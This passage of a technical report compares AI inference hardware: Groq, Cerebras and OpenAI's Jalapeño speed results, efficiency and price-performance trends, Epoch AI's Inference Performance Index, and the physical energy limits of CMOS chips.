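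Artificial Analysis tested the Groq system with Gemma 4 31B and prompts of 100,000 tokens. It sent 50 requests, one after another, and measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second. The next-fastest public service reached 870. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the Groq system was no faster, at 3,382. Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second on a set of coding questions, and a fifth of the answers came faster than 5,500 tokens per second. A demonstration on stage showed 10,996, which Nvidia's speaker labelled "self-reported". Speculative decoding would explain why the speed varies with the kind of text, since a draft model can predict code more easily than most prose.

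Memory bandwidth accounts for almost none of the time. If the model occupies the whole rack, the chips could read all of its parameters this often:

40,000,000 GB per second ÷ 31 GB ≈ 1.3 million reads per second

A read therefore takes about 0.8 microseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes another 0.2 microseconds at the rack's peak of 315 quadrillion operations per second. But at 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds, so reading and arithmetic make up about 0.3% of that time.

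Most of the remaining time must be spent waiting for the all-reduces described in the last section. NVIDIA explains that each transfer in an ordinary network begins with a fixed delay while the network chooses a link, synchronises the sender and receiver, and settles conflicts between messages. In this rack, 320 bytes take about 23 nanoseconds to cross a single link, but the delay from one chip to the next is 350 nanoseconds. If each pass yields one token, each of the model's 60 layers takes 4.9 microseconds, only as long as 14 of these delays.

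Nvidia shortens the delays by planning everything in advance. Before the model starts, a compiler (the program that translates the model into instructions for the chips) decides on which clock cycle each piece of data will leave one chip and arrive at another, so the chips don't have to request data or compete for a link. The chips send each 320-byte block of results as soon as it is ready, while the rest of the multiplication continues. The design leaves out caches and other circuits whose timing is hard to predict, because they would disrupt the plan.

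The drawback is limited memory capacity. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, more than twice as much as the whole Groq rack. Tom's Hardware estimates that a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand Groq chips across several racks. Nvidia therefore sells the rack for use alongside its Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 Rubin GPUs. The GPUs can do the prefill while the Groq chips do the decoding, or they can handle attention and hold the KV cache while the Groq chips run the feed-forward layers. In a third arrangement, the Groq chips run a small draft model for speculative decoding and the GPUs check its output.

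### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Chipmakers normally print many processors on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves nearly the whole wafer as a single chip. Shan and colleagues report that the company's CS-3 system has about 900,000 cores, 44 GB of SRAM and 21 PB per second of memory bandwidth. Messages between cores stay on the silicon instead of crossing cables between chips, so using a whole wafer is another way to reduce fixed delays.

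Cerebras's hardware has run much larger models in public tests than the Groq rack has. Cerebras (2026) reported that in May 2026 Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. This was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based service and 23 times that of the median provider. Artificial Analysis used a private endpoint, and Cerebras does not say how many users it was serving at once.

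At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 GB, so it needs at least 12 wafers for the parameters alone. Each wafer does its part of the calculation and passes the result on to the next. Cerebras also uses speculative decoding. Bandwidth does not limit the speed here either. Assuming that Kimi K2.6 uses about as many parameters per token as Kimi K2 (43 billion by Sankaralingam's count), reading them would take about one microsecond, while each token took about a thousand microseconds.

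The test included a complete request with a 10,000-token prompt, hidden reasoning and a 500-token answer. Cerebras took 5.6 seconds and Moonshot AI's official service took 163.7. At 981 tokens per second, the answer took about half a second of Cerebras's 5.6. Almost all of the time saved therefore came from faster prompt processing and reasoning.

Cerebras set an earlier speed record in May 2025, when Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second for it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Nvidia had set the previous record of 1,038 a week earlier with eight Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras complained that no cloud company offered customers Nvidia's speed, and inferred that Nvidia had served only one or two requests at a time, with its GPUs more than 99% idle. The later Kimi K2.6 result was well under half the Llama 4 Maverick speed, on a model with two and a half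 times as many parameters.

The company presented the CS4, a successor to the CS-3, in August 2026. It says the new system has a memory bandwidth of 43 PB per second and doubles the CS-3's token rate. Like Nvidia, the company now pairs its fast chips with GPUs for prefill. AMD supplies those GPUs under a July 2026 agreement.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself, uses HBM, as GPUs do, but is meant to remove the delays that stop GPUs from using that memory fully. It is not yet in wide service. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to start deploying it by the end of the year, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, expected most of the early output at the end of 2027.

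Each chip has 216 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB per second, nearly twice that of a B200. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a separate article about OpenAI's chip, describes how the memory works. The processor consists of 64 slices, each with its own section of HBM nearby, so a slice can read its share of the parameters without competing with the others. A fast network carries only the exchanges that combine partial results, and a weaker one carries all other traffic. On a GPU, reads travel through a more complicated shared memory system, which causes delays. These delays matter little when a large batch gives the chip other work to do in the meantime, but they slow it considerably when it serves only one user.

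This design works only if the software puts every piece of data in the right place. OpenAI uses its own AI models to write much of that software, and Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some speeds in under two weeks.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on InferenceX. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In each pair of figures below, Jalapeño's is listed first. Throughput counts input and output tokens together.

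| Model and Nvidia system | Peak throughput, tokens per second per kW | Shortest time for a whole request, seconds | Highest per-user speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 (670 billion parameters), GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters), GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 |

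Jalapeño thus produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt and finished a request 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI also reports a 104-fold advantage for DeepSeek R1, measured at 169 tokens per second per user, the highest speed that the GB300 reached. At that speed the Nvidia system has almost no throughput left, while Jalapeño can still serve a large batch. In ordinary operation, Jalapeño's lead is closer to 1.7 times.

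TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* objects to OpenAI's per-kilowatt comparison, which favours the 700-watt Jalapeño over Nvidia chips rated at 1,200 and 1,400 watts. Multiplying OpenAI's results by those ratings gives the output of each chip. By that measure, a GB300 produces about 20% more than a Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5, while a Jalapeño produces 11% more than the older GB200 on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's choice is still defensible, because electricity limits how many chips its data centres can hold.

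A chip's power rating also excludes the power used by the rest of the machine. By Shan and colleagues' figures, 128 Jalapeños and their host computers draw about 160 kW, or 1,250 watts per chip. In their comparison, which counts all the power a data centre takes from the grid, Jalapeño still beats Nvidia's Blackwell systems at almost every speed.

OpenAI tested both systems without speculative decoding, which operators of Nvidia systems commonly use. According to TechRadar, Jalapeño's lead in peak efficiency shrinks to about 1.5 times when the GB300 uses it. But Jalapeño still ran without it in that comparison, and should also gain from it. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding generally cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five.

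The most serious objection is that OpenAI published no comparison with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which uses the same generation of HBM as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers in August. Shan and colleagues made one from figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had released in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only the Rubin system used speculative decoding. The two were almost equal in output tokens per dollar. Both systems had immature software, so the order could easily change.

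OpenAI supplied all of Jalapeño's numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of maths problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. They did not run the full benchmark themselves.

### Shared load, long contexts and stand-in models

The fastest results come from machines with a single user. The public services that Artificial Analysis compared with the Groq rack were also serving other customers, so the rack's fourfold lead reflects both better hardware and the absence of other users. Its 3,431 tokens per second works out to 13 per chip if the model occupied all 256 chips, or 55 if it occupied the minimum of 62. A fully loaded B200 running the same model could produce up to about 6,000 tokens per second. More users would raise the Groq rack's total, but the published test did not measure by how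 much, or how much each user's output would slow.

Simple benchmarks omit the work that long conversations create. Jalapeño's tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens, whereas a coding agent sends dozens or hundreds of requests, each containing everything that came before. SemiAnalysis has built a newer test, AgentX, that replays recorded Claude Code and Codex sessions, including the pauses while the agents use tools. The median input is 140,000 tokens. In principle a service could reuse stored results for 99.2% of it, but only if it keeps each conversation's KV cache and can find it again quickly. Even at DeepSeek-V3's low 60 KB per token, the cache for a median input takes up 8.4 GB. Shan and colleagues warn that systems tuned for short single requests may do worse on AgentX, and at the time of OpenAI's announcement they had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño. The Groq rack has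 at least kept its speed with a 100,000-token prompt.

The models with the highest measured speeds are far weaker than the models most people want sped up. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and agentic work, Gemini 4 Neon scores 61. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at 3,431 and 1,459 tokens per second, each score 4. Cerebras's 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6 is better evidence of how fast large models can run, but Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters would fill 11 Groq racks, not counting the memory needed for conversations.

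Nvidia's answer is to combine those racks with its GPUs. It projects a gain of three to five times over Rubin GPUs alone for a model with two trillion parameters, based on a hypothetical enlarged version of GPT-OSS-120B.

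## Trend data on performance per watt and per dollar

Records of computing efficiency go back much further than AI chips. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues compared computers built since the 1940s and found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every year and a half, a pattern that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey and the AMD engineer Samuel Naffziger later found that the pace had slowed around 2000 to a doubling about every 2.7 years. Over ten years, efficiency increases about 100-fold at the old pace and about 13-fold at the new one.

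### Energy efficiency of AI chips

Published estimates for AI chips are much closer to the slower pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds that FLOP per joule grew 26% a year across 43 chips from 2010 to 2023, doubling every 3.0 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a faster rate for the leading GPUs and TPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers whole systems instead of single chips and finds that energy efficiency grew 34% a year between 2019 and 2025.

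| Dataset | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general, before 2000 | 59% | 1.5 | about 100 times |
| Computers in general, after 2000 | 29% | 2.7 | about 13 times |
| AI chips, 32-bit arithmetic | 26% | 3.0 | about 10 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit arithmetic | 34% | 2.4 | about 19 times |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit arithmetic | 40% | 2 | about 29 times |

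A forecaster who assumes that efficiency grows 40% a year instead of 26% expects almost three times as much computing from the same electricity after ten years. Much of the disagreement comes from the type of arithmetic measured. The 2023 estimate uses 32-bit numbers and leaves out tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that perform most AI computation. Chipmakers have put much of their effort into those circuits, so a 32-bit trend misses part of the progress. The most efficient chip in the 2023 dataset performed 0.3 trillion 32-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 trillion at 16 bits with its tensor cores, and Meta's MTIA chip performs up to 2.1 trillion.

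The estimates also depend on which chips are included. The 40% figure follows the leading chips, while the 26% figure is an average trend across a broader group. Pilz and colleagues used 57 supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Such systems improve in waves because their owners buy whatever chip is dominant at the time. Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90% of the computing power in the dataset between 2019 and 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 supplied more than half of the computing power by July 2024. Almost all of the efficiency gain came from better chips, with little from cooling or other equipment. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, although it includes about half of the systems used for the largest training runs.

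All three estimates stop before most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips entered service. A more recent survey, Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites price data from August 2026 but still uses the 34% figure for efficiency. The ratings of newer chips allow a rough update. At 16 bits, a B200 can do about 2.25 trillion operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as an H100. It went on sale about two years later, so the gain is roughly 26% a year. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, gained less. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that it has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, but its power rating is twice as high (1,400 watts compared with 700), so it does only 1.25 times as many 8-bit operations per joule. Nvidia designed it mainly for 4-bit arithmetic, where it does far better. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but they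 give no reason to expect more than the lower estimates if the number format stays the same.

Chips have gained speed faster than efficiency because each generation also draws more power. In the supercomputer dataset, performance per chip rose by about 60% a year. Heffernan cites a similar result from a January 2026 paper by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, who found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. If speed grows by 60% a year and efficiency by 34%, power per chip must grow by about 19%. Owners also bought more chips each year. Every year, the leading supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast and their power needs roughly doubled. By March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts.

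### Why memory has lagged behind arithmetic

None of these efficiency figures covers memory bandwidth, which limits decoding speed for a single user. Epoch AI found that the bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years between 2010 and 2023, while 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth grows between five- and sixfold. Ma and Patterson's comparison of Nvidia's GPUs, cited in the first section, shows a similar gap.

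The layout of the chip is one cause. HBM sits beside the processor, so the wires between them have to cross the processor's edge. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* explains that the edge has room for only a limited number of connections. But arithmetic units can fill the whole surface. A square processor that is twice as wide has four times the area for arithmetic units but only twice the edge for memory connections. Smaller transistors also let engineers fit more arithmetic units into the same area without lengthening the edge.

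Power is another constraint. According to HotHardware, the special circuits that drive signals sideways from the memory to the processor often use hundreds of watts in high-end chips. Adding bandwidth therefore leaves less power for arithmetic.

Arithmetic has also benefited from design changes that do little to speed up memory. In the 2023 dataset, switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores made a chip about eight times as fast on average, and switching to 8-bit cores made it 13 times as fast. On the H100, the gains were 15 and 30 times. Part of the gain comes from shorter numbers, which also help memory, since an 8-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to read as a 32-bit one. The rest comes from circuits that perform many multiplications at once, which do not speed up reads.

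The gap has been closing recently. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the H100 to the B200, about the same as the gain in 8-bit arithmetic, and 2.75-fold from the B200 to the Rubin GPU. Makers can also add memory without changing the processor. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has six stacks of newer memory instead of five. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* puts the H200's bandwidth at 4.8 TB per second, 45% more than the H100's.

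Sales data suggest the same change in priorities. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an Epoch AI chart in which the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grew 4.1-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two series may not cover the same years, and both grow mainly because companies are buying more chips.

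### Performance per dollar

The most detailed study of price-performance is an August 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. It covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 and estimates how much computing performance buyers got for an average dollar in each quarter. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, the study adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them:

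performance per dollar = sum of (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × units sold)

A chip that sells in large numbers therefore affects the average more than a better one that few companies buy. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times, but neither changes the average much. Part of their advantage comes from how the study measures price. Google and Amazon make these chips mostly for themselves, so the study uses the price they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia, it uses selling prices, which include Nvidia's high profit margin.

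The study measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the operations doesn't raise a chip's score. An H100, for example, gets the same score at 16 bits, where it can do 990 trillion operations per second, as at 8 bits, where it can do 1,980 trillion. This only partly corrects for lower precision in the newest chips. SemiAnalysis lists the B300, which uses the same silicon as the GB300, at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is nearly three times its 8-bit speed, so it scores higher at 4 bits than at 8.

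Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100 or H200, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell arrived. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 took about 79% of spending, and the H100 and H200 took 1%. At that point a GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter, billions of dollars |
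|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |

A trend fitted to 12 quarters with only one big change of generation is weak evidence about the next ten years. If growth continued at 49% a year, the gain over those ten years would be about 54-fold, with an interval of 22 to 159. A longer comparison gives some support for that rate. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years. The 2023 hardware study found slower growth, with 32-bit price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, or 39% a year.

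The figures use peak ratings and one representative price for almost every chip, and they leave out the rest of the server and the electricity. They also leave out Groq and Cerebras, whose chips were the fastest in the tests described in the previous section. A company that runs a model with long contexts may get much more or much less per dollar than the ratings imply.

### The Inference Performance Index

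The Epoch AI index mentioned in the first section, introduced in November 2026, is meant to deal with this problem. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* presents it as the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents each chip can handle at once.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the modelled workload. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache, and the model processes about 1,000 more. A coding agent makes requests like this late in a long job. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its links to other chips, and the low-precision number formats it supports.

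On this index a GB300 counts as 8 H200s or 25 H100s, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of either. To see why memory has such a large effect, suppose a model's parameters take up 500 GB and each user's cache takes 16 GB, about what DeepSeek-V3 would need for 262,000 tokens. Each group of linked GPUs stores one copy of the parameters and uses the rest of its memory for caches. The table shows how many users fit, next to the index values that Nexithon Technologies and iXBT report, converted so that an H100 equals 1.

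| System | GPUs in a group | Memory in the group, GB | Users per GPU in the example | Index value (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 640 | 1.0 | 1 |
| H200 | 8 | 1,128 | 4.9 | about 3 |
| B300 | 8 | 2,144 | 12.8 | about 13 |
| GB300 | 72 | about 19,300 | 16.3 | 25 |

The H200 has less than twice the memory of the H100, but the parameters fill most of an eight-GPU H100 server, so an H200 server has more than four times as much room for caches. The GB300 has more room per GPU than the B300 because 72 GPUs can share one copy of the parameters, while only eight share a copy in a B300 server. The example counts only storage, and a different model would change its numbers. The index also includes the time to read the caches, do the arithmetic and move data between chips. On the index, a GB300 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300, even though the two use the same silicon.

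The next step is much smaller. Nvidia's Vera Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index. The move from the H200 to the GB300 expanded groups from eight GPUs to 72, nearly doubled the memory per chip, and added hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Vera Rubin keeps the 72-GPU group and has about the same memory per GPU. Its main advantage for this workload is probably its faster memory.

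Li's other article, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), the figure cited in the first section, while their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to iXBT, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the peak computing power. Growth is likely to slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total.

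The index gives modelled throughput. When Epoch AI compared it with a GB300 running Kimi K3, the chip's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure. The index doesn't account for software quality or how efficiently a particular model runs. This error would distort comparisons between chips unless they all fell short by the same proportion, and one test can't show whether they do. Older chips have had more time to get well-tuned software, so they may come closer to their modelled speed. If they do, the GB300 is worth fewer than eight H200s in practice.

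### Nvidia's million-fold claim

Nvidia claims that throughput per megawatt has grown a million-fold over six generations of its chips, a span of 10 to 14 years depending on which chips are counted. Even over 14 years, the fastest of the three efficiency estimates for AI chips, 40% a year, gives only about a 110-fold gain, so the remaining factor of about 9,000 must come from other sources.

Number formats and tensor cores explain a large part of the speedup in AI hardware. The 32-bit trend of 26% a year compounds to a gain of about 25 times over 14 years. On an H100, tensor cores with 8-bit numbers are 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and going down to 4 bits roughly doubles the speed again. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1,500 times. Some of that is real progress in the circuits, since tensor cores do more multiplications with the same energy. The rest comes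 from less precise arithmetic, and developers cannot repeat the reduction from 32 bits to 4.

That leaves a factor of nearly 700. Nvidia's recent claims show how rack design, software and the choice of workload can account for it. *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (TechBriefly, 2026) describes a gain of up to 50 times in throughput per megawatt for the GB300 over the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) announces a further gain of up to 30 times for Vera Rubin over the GB300. Multiplied together, these two steps give a gain of up to 1,500 times.

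When both chips use 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only 1.25 times as efficient as the H100. If the GB300 uses 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 stays at 8-bit, the ratio rises to about 3.4. Nvidia would need another factor of about 15 to reach a 50-fold gain.

Some of the gain comes from rack design. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running the same model produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. The larger group can spread a mixture-of-experts model over more chips, so each chip reads fewer experts and uses each one for more users. NVIDIA attributes a 20-fold gain over the H200 in agents per megawatt to the 72-GPU links, software that distributes the experts, and 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

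Software can matter even more. Wing VC also reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 tokens per second to 3,660 on one model between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program. This 19-fold gain mostly reflects how bad the earlier software was. Gains are smaller on well-tuned systems. TechBriefly says Nvidia's software doubled throughput per GPU at some speeds in the months after October 2025. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software alone made Nvidia's existing hardware 20% to 85% faster in the latest round of MLPerf's training tests.

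Faster storage for old context can raise a GPU's output, and the gain can be mistaken for an improvement in the chip. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Without extra storage for KV caches, 60% of the prefill work repeated processing the system had already done. Adding a shared store made the same GPUs produce 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour.

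The workload and the speed at which systems are compared can change the result by a large factor. In tests on recorded coding sessions, NVIDIA found that a GB300 system produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. The likely reason for the difference is that Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one eight-GPU H200 server. Its parameters take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits and the server has 1,128 GB of memory, so the model has to be split between servers connected by slower links. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 GB and fits on one server.

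The speed at which each user receives tokens has a similar effect. SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, summarises SemiAnalysis tests in which Blackwell racks gave between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on the speed required for each user. The largest ratios occur near the older system's top speed, as with OpenAI's 104-fold lead for Jalapeño. Nexithon Technologies reports that Vera Rubin produces 804 tokens per second in total when each user gets 161 per second, but 48,929 when each user gets 32.

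Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 varies just as much. NVIDIA measured the 30-fold gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports a preliminary gain of more than tenfold on Kimi K3 with equal response times. For training, Trading Center's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* compares 1,024 GPUs of each kind on the same DeepSeek-V3 test. The GB300s took 8.03 minutes and the Rubin GPUs took 4.14.

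| Comparison | Measure | Vera Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens per second for each user | Throughput per megawatt | up to 30 times |
| Kimi K3, equal response times | Throughput per watt | more than 10 times |
| Inference Performance Index | Capacity per GPU | about 2.2 times |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | Speed per GPU | 1.9 times |

The training result is the best guide in this table to progress in the circuits, because training processes many tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units much busier than decoding does. The result also includes gains from memory, links and software. It is measured per GPU, and each recent generation of GPU has drawn more power than the one before. If a Rubin GPU also draws more than a GB300, the gain per joule is smaller than the gain per GPU.

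Nvidia's measure is still useful to a company that has a fixed supply of electricity and wants to run a particular model at a particular speed, because the company benefits from extra tokens whether they come from better transistors or better cables. But a million-fold gain on this measure is not the rate at which circuits improve, and the best results from different workloads shouldn't be multiplied together as if one customer could get them all. The move from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks gave a large one-time gain, as did the move to 4 bits. A forecast of energy per operation should start from the 26% to 40% annual improvement in the efficiency data, and data from the latest chips support the lower end of that range.

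## Physical limits on the efficiency of conventional chips

The efficiency gains of 26% to 40% a year described in the last section cannot continue indefinitely with the present kind of chip. Nearly all chips use CMOS, a transistor technology that stores each bit as electric charge and turns most of the charge's energy into heat when the bit changes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the best possible CMOS chip would do about 200 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's H100. The estimate covers arithmetic but not external memory, which often uses more energy than the arithmetic.

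### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy whenever it charges or discharges a transistor or a wire. It also loses some because a small current leaks through transistors that are not switching. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy figures, shown here in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules). DRAM is the ordinary kind of memory chip, and HBM also uses it.

| Operation | Energy, femtojoules |
|---|---|
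| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Fetching one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 |

The last three figures are for a single bit. Sending a whole 16-bit number across the chip takes as much energy as 64 operations, and fetching it from DRAM takes as much as 530. Moving data therefore takes far more energy than calculating with it, unless the chip uses each number many times after moving it.

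The gap between the energy used to compute and the energy used to fetch data has widened as transistors have shrunk. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares chips made on a 45-nanometre process with later ones made at 7 nanometres. The energy of a 32-bit operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules), while fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. Fetching them from HBM uses 250 to 450 picojoules. Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, but a centimetre of wire needs about as much charge as it did 15 years ago.

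Measurements on GPUs give higher figures for both arithmetic and memory. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.70 picojoules for a 16-bit operation in the matrix units of Nvidia's A100 and 13.1 picojoules for each bit read from HBM. The memory itself uses only 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules, and carrying the bit through the processor uses the rest. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 per bit for the H100. Both papers rely on the same published microbenchmarks, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

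With the H100 figures, one can estimate the energy of a token from Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits for a single user:

- reading 64 GB of parameters takes about 6.0 joules;
- doing 62 billion operations takes about 0.03 joules.

Perfectly efficient arithmetic would save about half a percent of the energy used to serve this user. Arithmetic's real share of the energy is somewhat larger, because matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size and fill the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 serving small batches did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the work required. The padding and the on-chip data traffic it causes took up to a fifth of the energy above the chip's idle draw. With about 186 users in the batch, reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic would take equal amounts of energy.

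### The Landauer limit

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from a 1961 paper by the physicist Rolf Landauer. He argued that a device must release heat when it destroys information. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, explain this with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so once the inputs are gone nobody can work out which pair it was. The least heat that physics requires for each lost bit is

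kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ho and colleagues give the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The slip makes little difference to their result, because the ranges in their model are much wider.

The limit applies to each bit of information lost, and an operation may lose more or less than one bit. A gate whose inputs are nearly always the same loses very little information, and reversible computing, which loses none, has no minimum energy in theory. Real devices may also be unable to reach the limit. Thermal noise would constantly flip a bit held in place by only kT ln 2 of energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much.

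### A model of the best possible CMOS chip

Ho and colleagues add up two kinds of energy for each operation:

transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per length × length × number of wires × voltage²

A wire's capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. The model applies to 4-bit arithmetic, which uses less energy than longer formats, so its ceiling on efficiency is optimistic. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose the range they expect to contain the best achievable value.

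| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average wire length, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The number of switches comes from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 368 transistors when built from standard parts, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 to allow for optimisation. About a tenth of the transistors on a chip typically switch at any one time, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits raise the total tenfold. An H100 has an overhead of about that size. It has some 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a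 third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

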